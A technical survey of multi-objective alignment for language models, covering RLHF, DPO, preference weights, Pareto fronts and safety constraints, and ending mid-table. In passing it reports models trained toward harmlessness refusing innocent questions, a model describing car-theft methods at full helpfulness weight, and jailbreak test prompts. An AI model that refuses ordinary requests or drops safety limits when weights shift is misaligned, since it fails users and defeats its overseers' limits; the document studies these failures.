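# Multi-objective alignment of language models: adjustable trade-offs under safety constraints

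## Background: several objectives, one model, and limits that should not move

Multi-objective alignment means training or steering a language model toward several qualities at once, such as helpfulness, brevity and harmlessness, rather than toward one overall notion of a good answer. In its adjustable form, the model's user or operator sets how much each quality counts and can change the setting later. Some behaviour should stay within fixed limits at every setting.

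Suppose two people ask a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for someone on warfarin, a blood thinner. A hospital doctor wants the mechanism (ibuprofen irritates the stomach lining and hampers platelets, adding to warfarin's effect), the size of the added bleeding risk, and advice on which blood test to repeat. A frightened patient who took two ibuprofen tablets an hour ago wants a few plain sentences saying to take no more, call a doctor or pharmacist today, and go to hospital at once if there are signs of bleeding. The detail the doctor needs would overwhelm the patient. The chatbot should not tell either of them that the combination is harmless, or invent a change to the warfarin dose.

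Medical benchmarks already test both behaviour that should vary with the reader, such as technical depth, and behaviour that should not, such as referring someone to emergency care. HealthBench, a 2025 collection of healthcare conversations, includes a theme on matching complexity and vocabulary to the user's expertise, whether clinician or layperson. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests that includes HealthBench, the benchmark also has a subset of 3,671 examples with 34 criteria that several physicians validated for critical behaviours such as emergency referral.

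### From comparisons to a reward, and from a reward to a model

Developers usually shape a language model's behaviour after its initial training on text, and the classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's responses to the same prompt. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number as a score. Finally, they trained the language model to produce responses that get higher scores.

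The reward model needs a rule that connects numbers to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ for a prompt $x$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of one unit gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Fitting means choosing $r$ to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. This is equivalent to minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the response the labeller preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected. This loss depends only on differences in reward, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change it.

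Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank four to nine responses at a time because one ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons. The resulting signal is useful but rough. Labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they had not been trained on with about 70% accuracy.

A language model that simply chased this number would drift toward responses that the reward model overrates. So the training objective includes a charge for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model as it stood before this stage. Mathematically a language model is a policy, $\pi(y \mid x)$, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and RLHF looks for the policy that solves

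$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL term (for Kullback-Leibler divergence) is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they diverge, and $\beta$ sets how heavily it is penalized. The penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

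This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took from earlier work and put to new use:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. If we solve the formula for $r$ and substitute the result into the objective, the objective for each prompt becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi^*)$, which is largest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

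The best policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Suppose the reference model has just two answers to the warfarin question, a plain one with probability 90% and reward 0, and a technical one with probability 10% and reward 1. The technical answer's probability rises to 23% with $\beta = 1$ and to 86% with $\beta = 0.25$, which is a weaker penalty.

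With real text nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it is a sum over every possible response. RLHF therefore approaches the optimum by trial and error, usually with a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization). Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, avoids the sum. Solving the formula for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$, and since two responses to the same prompt share the same $Z(x)$, it cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy and the reference model. Let $s(y) = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ stand for the probabilities that the two models give to response $y$. The loss on one comparison is then

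$$-\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)$$

A developer can minimize the DPO loss directly on a file of comparisons, without a separate reward model or sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO performed at least as well as RLHF with PPO in experiments on sentiment control, summarization and dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters.

### Fixed data or fresh responses

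DPO in this form is offline training because the policy learns from a fixed dataset and generates no new responses during training. In online training, the current policy generates responses, a reward model or another judge scores them, and the policy learns from the scores. Usage varies slightly. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025) cites Ouyang and colleagues' InstructGPT paper for the offline setting because its human comparisons form a fixed set. InstructGPT's PPO step is online, however, if training is classified by where the responses come from, since the current policy generates them.

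Online training tends to produce a better model than offline training, but it takes more compute and time and is less stable, according to the work reviewed in *Humanline* (2025). One explanation, given in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025), is that an offline policy trains on text from the reference model but must later continue its own text, which may look quite different. Controlled experiments in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) point to another cause. Iterative versions of DPO use an explicit preference model to label new responses, and that model was a key factor in their advantage. Zhang then built an offline method that first learns such a model and then transfers its judgements to the policy. It performed about as well as iterative DPO and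 cut training time by about 42%. If this result generalizes, fixed data can provide much of the benefit of online training.

That would help multi-objective alignment, where much of the usable data already exists as fixed datasets. HelpSteer, for instance, has human scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity on responses to 10,459 prompts. UltraFeedback covers 63,967 prompts and uses GPT-4 instead of human judges.

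### Weights and the Pareto front

InstructGPT had a single reward, and the instructions to labellers set its trade-off between helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, which nobody could adjust after training. When a user asked for something potentially harmful, Ouyang and colleagues had labellers put helpfulness first for the training data. In the final evaluation, they had labellers put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because this was what they cared about. They left a better treatment of such conflicts to later work.

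The alternative is to fit a separate reward $r_i$ for each objective and to state the balance openly as preference weights $w = (w_1, \dots, w_N)$, non-negative numbers that sum to one. The simplest way to use them is scalarization by a weighted sum, $r_w = \sum_i w_i r_i$, which replaces $r$ in the formulas above. In the warfarin example, with $\beta = 0.25$, the technical answer might score 1 for depth and 0 for plainness, and the plain answer the reverse. At weights of 0.9 on depth and 0.1 on plainness, the best policy then gives the technical answer 73% of the time. Changing the weights to 0.2 and 0.8, with the same data and reward models, lowers this to 1%.

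One model is a Pareto improvement on another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. If one model scores 0.6 on depth and 0.5 on plainness and a second scores 0.7 on both, no choice of weights would give anyone a reason to use the first. The Pareto front is the set of achievable results that cannot be improved on in this way, so any gain on one objective means a loss on another. Picking a point on the front requires a judgement about which objectives matter more, and the weights express that judgement.

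Measurement can show whether two objectives conflict. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) counted how often two objectives favour different responses in the same pair. In HelpSteer, helpfulness disagreed with correctness in 2.7% of pairs, with coherence in 6.7%, and with concision in 77.4%. They then trained models at several weights. When helpfulness was combined with correctness or coherence, both scores rose at every weight, but helpfulness and concision traded off against each other. An adjustable balance between helpfulness and correctness would serve no purpose on such data.

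The same forecast failed on UltraFeedback. Disagreement there was modest, between 16% and 19%, yet every trained model scored worse than the reference on the second objective. Much of this apparent conflict came from long, repetitive answers, with some models averaging around 970 words. When Tsoi and Dönmez suppressed the repetition, both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15. They trained each model only once, so small differences deserve little weight. Still, the measurement problem is serious, because reward model scores can make repetitive writing look like a conflict of values.

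### What may be traded and what may not

A weighted sum lets a large enough gain on one objective offset a loss on any other, including harmlessness. Suppose a harmful response scores 1 point higher on detail than a safe alternative but 5 points lower on harmlessness. With equal weights of 0.5, its total is 2 points lower, so the safe response wins. If the user changes the weights to 0.9 for detail and 0.1 for harmlessness, its total is 0.4 points higher, and the harmful response wins. The user may not have intended this, since they only asked for more detail.

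A constraint works differently. It uses a cost $c(x,y)$, a score of how harmful a response is, and a safety budget $\tau$ that the cost may not exceed:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i w_i r_i(x,y)\Big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big] \le \tau$$

When training limits the average cost of a model's responses, no amount of reward compensates for going over the limit. Safe RLHF, a training method from Dai and colleagues, sets this kind of limit. A limit on the average still leaves room for a few very harmful responses among many harmless ones. A limit on every response would be stricter and harder to guarantee.

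Companies make the same distinction in ordinary language. Under Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, the models should weigh the values at stake in a nuanced way when avoiding harm. The constitution also lists hard constraints, one of which is never to give significant help to a bioweapons attack.

The mathematics does not determine which concerns should be limits and which should be weighted objectives. In the warfarin case, a false assurance of safety clearly calls for a limit, but how much caution to add to a correct answer could be treated as either. Someone has to decide, and it will often be someone other than the person who sets the weights.

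### Choosing the balance when the model is in use

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, by Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), is a fairly clear starting point for the demand for models with an adjustable balance. They objected that RLHF fits models to an average preference and treats disagreement between people as noise. They wrote that a model could do better by presenting the whole range of reasonable answers, matching the spread of opinion in a given population, or following a perspective that someone specifies. They called the last of these steerable pluralism. They expected customization to stay within guardrails and conceded that deciding what users may steer toward is partly subjective.

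The roadmap also proposed a test of steerability. Let each $f$ be a way of combining the objectives into one number, such as a weighted sum with particular weights, and let $M_f$ be the model steered to $f$. The model is steerable if $M_f$ scores at least as well on $f$ as the same model under any other setting. In the medical example, the doctor's setting must produce the best answers by the doctor's weights. Adding up $f(M_f)$ over all the trade-offs of interest gives a score that increases with both answer quality and steering accuracy. Sorensen and colleagues knew of no standard benchmark of this type for language models, and more than a year later *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) still reported none and adapted two existing datasets for the purpose. Many philosophers hold that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no exchange rate between them exists. The roadmap itself raises the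 objection that a method built on weights cannot accommodate this view.

*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) connected the roadmap to an existing field in which an agent receives a vector of rewards, one per objective. If the desired trade-off is unknown or may change, the agent can learn a set of policies and leave the choice among them until run time. Most algorithms in the field are efficient for only two to four objectives, but a model of human values such as Schwartz's theory, which has ten basic values, would need more.

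The main practical reason to postpone the choice is to avoid repeated training runs. The direct approach trains a separate model for each setting of the weights. With weights in steps of 0.1, that means 11 models for two objectives, 66 for three, and 1,001 for five. Fu, Hou and colleagues write in *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability* that existing methods also need significant retraining whenever a new objective is added. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares methods by the number of models they train: one per setting for separate training, one per objective for merging specialists, and one in total for a preference-conditioned policy, which reads the weights as part of its input.

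The argument is weaker for small models and few objectives. Tsoi and Dönmez trained only small add-on matrices for each setting, which take little storage. For settings in between, they tried using the nearest trained model or blending the two neighbouring ones, without further training. Both approaches helped, but neither consistently matched a model trained for the exact weights. A coarse grid of models is therefore practical in some cases, but less precise.

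*Pluralistic AI Alignment Requires Inference-Time Multi-Objective Control*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), takes the stronger view that retraining a large model for each set of preferences is infeasible. It concludes that control has to move from training to deployment, and it combines three lines of research to achieve this. Offline multi-objective reinforcement learning provides ways to represent trade-offs and choose among them using fixed data. In *TORA*, for example, Li, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) train a separate planning model for each objective and combine the models at the moment of use according to the user's preferences. Offline safe reinforcement learning provides methods for handling constraints, and multi-objective alignment of language models adds the requirement to avoid retraining. The paper proposes that training should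 produce reusable representations of objectives and of safety, which a controller then combines on request.

Researchers had already combined the first two lines of work outside language models. *An Offline Adaptation Framework for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* infers the desired trade-off from a few demonstrations. It uses safe demonstrations to extend the method to safety limits, even when nobody has stated the threshold.

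For language models, the question is whether a single system, trained largely on fixed data, can let a user choose any $w$ and still keep the cost within $\tau$ without further training. Changing $w$ changes which responses are likely, and therefore the average cost, so a model that stays within $\tau$ when it answers the frightened patient may exceed it when someone raises the level of detail for the doctor.

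## What a weighted sum of rewards can reach, and how control is scored

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty links the preference weights to the model's behaviour once the weighted sum takes the place of the single reward:

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_w(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i r_i(x,y)\Big)$$

Comparing two responses to the same prompt removes $Z_w(x)$:

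$$\log\frac{\pi_w(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_w(y_2 \mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i\big(r_i(x,y_1)-r_i(x,y_2)\big)$$

The weights shift the log-odds between two responses in proportion to how much the responses differ on each objective.

*Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) applies the formula to ordinary RLHF, where each labeller gives one overall verdict. (Its method, also called Panacea, is a single model that takes the weights as input.) Suppose labellers agree on how detailed and how plain each answer is, but half the labels come from people who weight detail at 0.9 and plainness at 0.1, and half from people with the reverse weights. Maximizing the labellers' average reward then gives the model for weights of 0.5 and 0.5, which suits neither group.

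### Can the weights reach every trade-off?

Researchers disagree about whether weighted sums of rewards can reach the entire Pareto front. Zhong and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, weighted sums recover the entire front for almost every choice of weights. In their paper on *ParetoHqD*, a method for selecting training data to match a preference, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that weighted sums miss any part of the front that curves inward.

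A small example shows how both can be right. Suppose there are three possible answers to the warfarin question, scored on detail and plainness. A technical answer scores (1, 0), a plain one scores (0, 1), and a hybrid, somewhat detailed and somewhat readable, scores (0.4, 0.4). None is a Pareto improvement on another. With weight $w$ on detail, their totals are $w$, $1-w$ and 0.4. Either $w$ or $1-w$ is always at least 0.5, so no weighting selects the hybrid. (Had it scored 0.6 on both, it would win for any $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6.)

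A model that gives the technical answer or the plain one with equal probability has an average score of (0.5, 0.5), which beats the hybrid on both objectives. If the goal is average reward, the hybrid is therefore not on the Pareto front, and the weighted sum loses nothing by missing it.

The proof also uses the coin-flip. Given any two policies, a third can follow one with probability $\alpha$ and the other with probability $1-\alpha$, and its average rewards lie on the straight line between theirs. The set of achievable averages is therefore convex, meaning it has no dents. At any point on the outer edge of a convex set, a straight line (or a plane, with three objectives) can touch the set while leaving all of it on one side. The slope of that line gives weights for which the point is optimal. The argument still holds with the KL penalty, because the penalty on a mixture is never larger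 than the average of the two separate penalties. Zhong and colleagues treat the DPO loss in the same way, but a coin-flip between two policies can have a worse DPO loss than the average of their two losses. Averaging the policies' log-probabilities instead of their probabilities fixes the argument.

Gu and colleagues reason about individual examples in a dataset, where no coin flip is available. They add that a weighted total is ambiguous, because at equal weights, examples scoring (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) both total 0.5, though they suit different people. They instead treat a preference as a direction. They draw a ray from the ideal point, where every reward is at its maximum, through a compromise point that depends on the weights, and pick the examples closest to the ray. In the warfarin example at equal weights, the ray runs from (1, 1) through (0.5, 0.5) and passes exactly through the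 hybrid. Their argument is a sound objection to selecting examples by weighted totals. It is less convincing against weighted sums in general, because they also define a model's performance as its average reward, and for an unrestricted policy the front of average rewards has no dents.

For a chatbot, though, each response often matters more than the average. A patient who asks for an equal balance gets one answer, and under the coin-flip that answer has a 50% chance of being the technical one. The KL penalty reduces this problem but does not remove it. If the reference model gives all three answers equal probability and $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy at equal weights gives the technical answer 42% of the time, the plain answer 42% and the hybrid 16%.

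### What the network has to be able to represent

For the coverage theorem, Zhong and colleagues also assume that their network can reach the optimum for every choice of weights and represent every probability distribution over responses. They consider both assumptions easy to satisfy. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) are more cautious. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, they guarantee only the "supported" points, those that maximize some weighted sum, and call the convexity result an idealization for any single network.

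*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) shows that a weighted sum can miss Pareto-optimal results when capacity is short. Hu and colleagues analysed linear networks that learn several regression tasks through one shared layer. If the layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, every task reaches its optimum at once, with no trade-off. With fewer units, the tasks compete. In their example of three tasks sharing one unit, the achievable results form four intersecting surfaces, and no weighting reaches a well-balanced Pareto-optimal result that lies in a valley where three of them meet. Hu and colleagues propose randomization as a remedy, which is the coin-flip again. Zhong and colleagues adapted their convexity proof from this paper.

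The dispute is therefore about whether a trained network can imitate a mixture of policies. A language model can do so in principle because it samples its responses. How well it does so with limited capacity has to be tested, and small linear networks are a poor guide. The smooth, convex fronts that Zhong and colleagues cite from their model are weak evidence of full coverage, because results that exactly maximize weighted sums always trace a convex curve, whether or not the true front has dents between them.

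### Tchebycheff scalarization

Weighted sums are not the only way to turn several rewards into one number. Tchebycheff scalarization looks at the objective that falls furthest short of its ideal value $z_i$, after weighting, and tries to make that shortfall as small as possible. Applied to single responses, it replaces the weighted sum with the reward

$$r_T(x,y) = -\max_i \; w_i\big(z_i - r_i(x,y)\big)$$

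In the warfarin example, with equal weights and an ideal of 1 on both objectives, the technical answer falls short by 1 on plainness, or 0.5 after weighting. The plain answer falls short by the same amount on detail. The hybrid falls short by 0.6 on each objective, or 0.3 after weighting, so it wins. It still wins for any weight on detail between 0.375 and 0.625.

The result changes if the shortfall is measured on average scores. The coin-flip averages 0.5 on each objective, so its weighted shortfall is 0.25, lower than the hybrid's 0.3. Zhong and colleagues compare average scores in their general definition, but take the maximum within each response in their RLHF objective. Only the per-response version reliably favours a compromise answer over a random choice between extremes.

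The method needs a value for $z_i$, but the highest possible output of a reward model is hard to know. Zhong and colleagues therefore found the method less suitable for RLHF than for DPO, where the best possible value of each objective is zero. In their DPO experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness, the method and the weighted sum produced nearly the same front, with the weighted sum slightly ahead.

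### Uneven steps and unequal scales

Even where the weights can reach every point, equal changes in the weights do not produce equal changes in behaviour. Suppose only the technical and plain answers exist, the reference model favours neither, and $\beta = 0.1$. Raising the weight on detail from 0 to 0.3 increases the technical answer's probability from practically zero to 2%, while raising the weight from 0.4 to 0.6 increases that probability from 12% to 88%. The model gives the technical answer 25%, 50% and 75% of the time when the weight on detail is about 0.445, 0.5 and 0.555, respectively.

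Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, give a formula for this effect. For two objectives and a fixed set of responses, the speed at which the result moves along the front as $w$ changes is

$$v(w) = \frac{1}{\beta}\sqrt{w^2+(1-w)^2}\;\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_w}(r_1-r_2)$$

where the position on the front includes the KL penalty. The variance measures how much the policy's own responses still differ in the trade-off they make. Once the policy has settled on one kind of answer, there is little left for the weights to change. In the example, the variance at $w = 0.2$ is about 1% of its value at the midpoint.

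Jiang and colleagues correct for this by choosing weights based on the distances between results. Their procedure, SURF, starts with evenly spaced weights, trains briefly at each, and measures how far apart neighbouring results lie. It then picks new weights that should divide the front into equal lengths, and repeats. They tested it on a model with 0.5 billion parameters that summarized Reddit posts, with one reward for quality and one for faithfulness. With the same training budget per model, the variation in the gaps between neighbouring results (standard deviation divided by mean) fell from 0.65 to 0.30. The ratio of the largest gap to the smallest fell from 5.9 to 2.9 on average, but the second figure is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 5.4. The theory covers only two objectives.

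Reward scales cause a further distortion. If detail is scored from 0 to 10 and plainness from 0 to 1, equal weights act like weights of 0.91 and 0.09 on rewards with the same range. Zhong and colleagues multiplied the outputs of their own reward models by five to match the scale of a publicly released one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the scale also reflects how consistent the labellers were, because stronger agreement produces larger differences in reward. An objective on which labellers agree can therefore count for more than its stated weight.

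Rescaling each reward by its minimum and maximum helps, but it requires knowing the range. Lee and colleagues avoid this by ranking each response against others in the same batch, but they use the ranks only to choose which weights to train on, and the policy still learns from the raw weighted sum. SURF also depends on the scale of the rewards, because stretching one reward changes which results count as equally spaced.

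### How much of the conflict is real?

All of this matters only if the objectives conflict. Lee and colleagues measured how often two reward models ranked the same pair of responses in the same order (50% would be chance). Reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness agreed only 26% of the time on both dialogue datasets. Those for summary quality and faithfulness agreed 44% of the time, which is close to chance, so there is little systematic trade-off to control.

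Some of the conflict between objectives in dialogue comes from a faulty reward model. On one dataset, models with a high weight on harmlessness learned to refuse innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training rewarded these refusals, while a different harmlessness model penalized them.

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* that the conflict comes from the prompts, because no response to a plainly harmful request can be both safe and helpful, however many the model tries. To test this, they sampled 16, 32 and 64 responses to each prompt. At every sample size, more than 30% of responses to harmful prompts got the lowest helpfulness score. They then used DPO to train models on the best and worst responses, teaching helpfulness and safety one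 after the other. The rate of harmless responses rose above 97%, but the models won only 34% to 46% of helpfulness comparisons, against 50% for the starting model. Training on both kinds of data together gave win rates of 53% to 54%. Larger samples did not steadily improve results with either training method.

Their remedy, MORA, rewrites the prompts. A language model combines a harmful request with an unrelated legitimate one, so that a good response can help with one part and refuse the other. The target model answers each of four rewritten versions eight times. Huang and colleagues keep the version with the widest reward gap between its best safe response and its worst unsafe one, and train on that pair. A model trained on these prompts together with helpfulness data was harmless 96.5% of the time and won 79.1% of helpfulness comparisons. Among competing methods, the most harmless scored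 95.0% on harmlessness and 69.1% on helpfulness, and the most helpful scored 69.4% and 75.0%.

These are large gains, but they don't show that the trade-off has disappeared. Huang and colleagues measured harmlessness on a set of harmful requests and helpfulness on a separate set of general instructions. A model can do well on both by telling the two kinds of prompt apart, without any single response being both more helpful and safer. In the sampling test, the judge was also told to ignore whether a response was illegal or dangerous when scoring its helpfulness. A refusal is then bound to score badly, so the ceiling on purely harmful prompts partly reflects how helpfulness was defined. The results do support the claim that better training prompts can avoid much of the loss of helpfulness on ordinary questions, which is a reason to fix the data before offering users a choice between safety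 and usefulness.

### Scoring an adjustable model

Researchers test an adjustable model by running it at several weights and recording its average reward on each objective. Suppose a model has these results:

| Weight on detail | Detail | Plainness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Hypervolume is the area (or volume, with more objectives) between a chosen reference point and the results. With the reference point at (0, 0), each result covers the rectangle below and to the left of it, and the four rectangles together cover an area of 0.52. The result at 0.7 adds nothing because the one at 0.3 is better on both objectives.

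The inner product multiplies each score by the user's weight for it and adds up the results to give the total reward. Here the four values are 0.90, 0.67, 0.53 and 0.90, with a mean of 0.75. The smallest, 0.53, is the score of the worst-served preference. Lee and colleagues also report the preference gap, the difference between the scores of the best-served and worst-served preferences, which is 0.37.

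Span is how far an objective's score moves across the settings, which is 0.7 for both objectives in this example. A reversal is a step in which an objective's weight and score move in opposite directions. Raising the weight on detail from 0.3 to 0.7 lowers the detail score from 0.6 to 0.5, which is the only reversal in the six steps (three for each objective).

No single score is enough to measure control. For example, one other model produces the same four results in the opposite order, so a user who asks for detail gets plainness. Another scores 0.75 on both objectives whatever the weights.

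| | Original model | Order reversed | Weights ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Mean inner product | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Worst-served preference | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Preference gap | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Span | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Reversals (of 6) | 1 | 5 | 0 |

Hypervolume ignores which weights produced which result, so it is the same when the control works backwards. The model that ignores the weights ties or wins on every measure except span, although a patient who wanted plainness of 0.9 would have to accept 0.75. Lee and colleagues similarly warn that the preference gap can be small simply because a model ignores the preference. Span is large for a model that moves a long way between results, even if those results are bad.

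Changing the reference point can reverse a ranking. Moving it from (0, 0) to (−1, −1) puts the original model ahead of the one that ignores the weights, by 3.32 to 3.06. Lee and colleagues set theirs just below the worst score of any method they compared, so adding a weak competitor can change every method's hypervolume. Hypervolume also depends on the units of the scores. Zhong and colleagues report hypervolumes of 915 for Panacea and 517 for a method that merges separately trained experts when they measure rewards. When they train with DPO and measure accuracy, the hypervolumes are 0.322 and 0.319. Neither the hypervolumes nor the gaps between them can be compared across the two settings.

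The scores also disagree in real experiments. When Lee and colleagues compared five methods on summarization, their reimplementation of Panacea had the highest mean inner product but the lowest hypervolume and the lowest score for its worst-served preference. Evenness of spacing can also mislead. On a standard test problem in which an agent weighs treasure against travel time, Jiang and colleagues found that merging two experts gave almost perfectly evenly spaced results, but they all lay below the front, so a user should not want any of them.

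None of these measures tests a safety constraint. If harmlessness is one of the objectives, a model's span grows when it becomes more harmful at zero weight on harmlessness. Zhong and colleagues give an example in which the user asks about ways to steal a car. Their model refuses when all the weight is on harmlessness and describes methods when all of it is on helpfulness, which counts as good control. Testing a safety limit requires measuring the safety cost separately at every setting. Suppose the budget is 0.1 and the costs at four settings are 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.20. The average cost of 0.075 is within the budget, but any user who chooses the last setting gets a model at twice the limit.

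## Training adjustable models from fixed datasets

A fixed dataset of responses contains many trade-offs, since some answers are long and thorough and others are short and plain. The simplest way to train an adjustable model on it is to score every response, write the scores into the prompt, and fine-tune the model to reproduce the response. Users can then change the scores in the prompt to get a different kind of answer.

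### Writing the scores into the prompt

Dong, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA developed an early version, *SteerLM* (2023). They first trained a model on Open Assistant, a crowdsourced set of conversations, to predict how people had rated responses on seven attributes such as quality, humour and toxicity. They used this model to label other datasets that lacked such ratings, then fine-tuned a language model to produce each response from its prompt and labels. They kept the poor responses because a model that sees them with their low scores can learn how they differ from good ones. Finally, they sampled new responses with quality set to its maximum of 9, labelled each response with the attributes it actually showed, and fine-tuned the model again.

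Their 43-billion-parameter model scored 104.2% of ChatGPT 3.5's total on the 80 prompts of the Vicuna benchmark, with GPT-4 as judge. This tested quality at only one setting (quality and helpfulness at 9, everything else at 0), so it provides little evidence of how well the settings control the model's output.

Dong and colleagues included no control for hate speech or personal information, because they always wanted these to be absent. They kept toxicity and violence adjustable, since a game developer might want a foul-mouthed character. Leaving out a control does not limit hate speech, because nothing in the training loss penalizes it.

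The loss also does not measure whether an answer matches the requested scores. *HelpSteer2* (2024) describes a correction, SteerLM 2.0, in which the original model generates several responses to each prompt and a KL loss then moves the model toward those most likely to earn the requested scores. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), a modified version of SteerLM drifted far from its starting point and reached very high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. DPO did not have this problem. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) moves the conditioning into pretraining and uses a separate channel that text in the conversation cannot overwrite.

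Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, applied the idea to trade-offs. They scored each response with one reward model per objective, rescaled the scores to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and added them to the prompt. The loss is that of ordinary fine-tuning, with the rewards as extra input:

$$-\sum_t \log \pi\big(y_t \mid x,\; r_1(x,y),\dots,r_N(x,y),\; y_{<t}\big)$$

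Here $y_t$ is the next token (a word or part of a word) and $y_{<t}$ is the response so far.

Users have preference weights, however, and the model needs target scores. The obvious conversion is linear, so that a weight of 0.5 becomes a target halfway between the lowest and highest reward in the data. A user who cares equally about detail and plainness would then be requesting an answer that is mediocre on both. Yang and colleagues use a different formula for the target $R_i$, loosely derived from maximizing the weighted sum under a limit on how high the scores can be together:

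$$R_i = \begin{cases} r_i^{\max} & \text{if } w_i \ge 1/N \\ r_i^{\min} + N w_i\,(r_i^{\max} - r_i^{\min}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With two objectives and equal weights, both targets are the maximum. At weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the first target is the maximum and the second is 60% of the way to the maximum. This formula worked better than the linear conversion in their tests. Gu and colleagues object that it ignores differences between weights above $1/N$. With three objectives, for example, weights of (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.4, 0.6, 0) produce identical prompts, so the model cannot distinguish between these two users.

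With Llama-2 7B and two rewards, the method took 54 GPU hours to train on the fixed data, compared with 1,477 for training five separate models by reinforcement learning. An optional online stage adds about 50 hours per round. The model generates 20,000 responses aimed at reward targets near the Pareto front, and the reward models score them. Training then continues on the responses that reach the 70th percentile on at least one reward, mixed with original data that pass the same filter.

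Yang and colleagues obtained better trade-off fronts than both separate reinforcement learning and merging experts, on dialogue and on summarization. They suggest that their lead on summarization may partly reflect the competing methods' starting point, a fine-tuned model that had already lost some of the base model's faithfulness to the source text.

Anyone who can write the targets can also request a low score for harmlessness. Yang and colleagues warn that this affects every method of this type and recommend additional checks and filters.

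Guo, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Preference Optimization*, added a second training stage in which the preferred response depends on the user's request. If the user sets a target $t_i$ for an objective, a response with score $r_i$ gets a reward of $-|r_i - t_i|$, which is highest when the score matches the target. If there is no target, the reward is $r_i$. A weighted sum of these rewards determines which of two responses is preferred, and a DPO loss trains the model on these preferences. All else equal, an answer that scores 2 out of 5 for detail is preferred to one that scores 5 if the target is 2, but not if the target is 5.

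This stage used about 120,000 comparisons to train Mistral-7B, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10. The harmlessness test used 200 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

| Model and setting | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 5.99 | 8.02 | 5.14 |
| Helpfulness set to 5 | 7.11 | 8.30 | 3.37 |
| Honesty set to 5 | 6.22 | 8.66 | 5.27 |
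| Harmlessness set to 5 | 4.09 | 6.37 | 7.30 |

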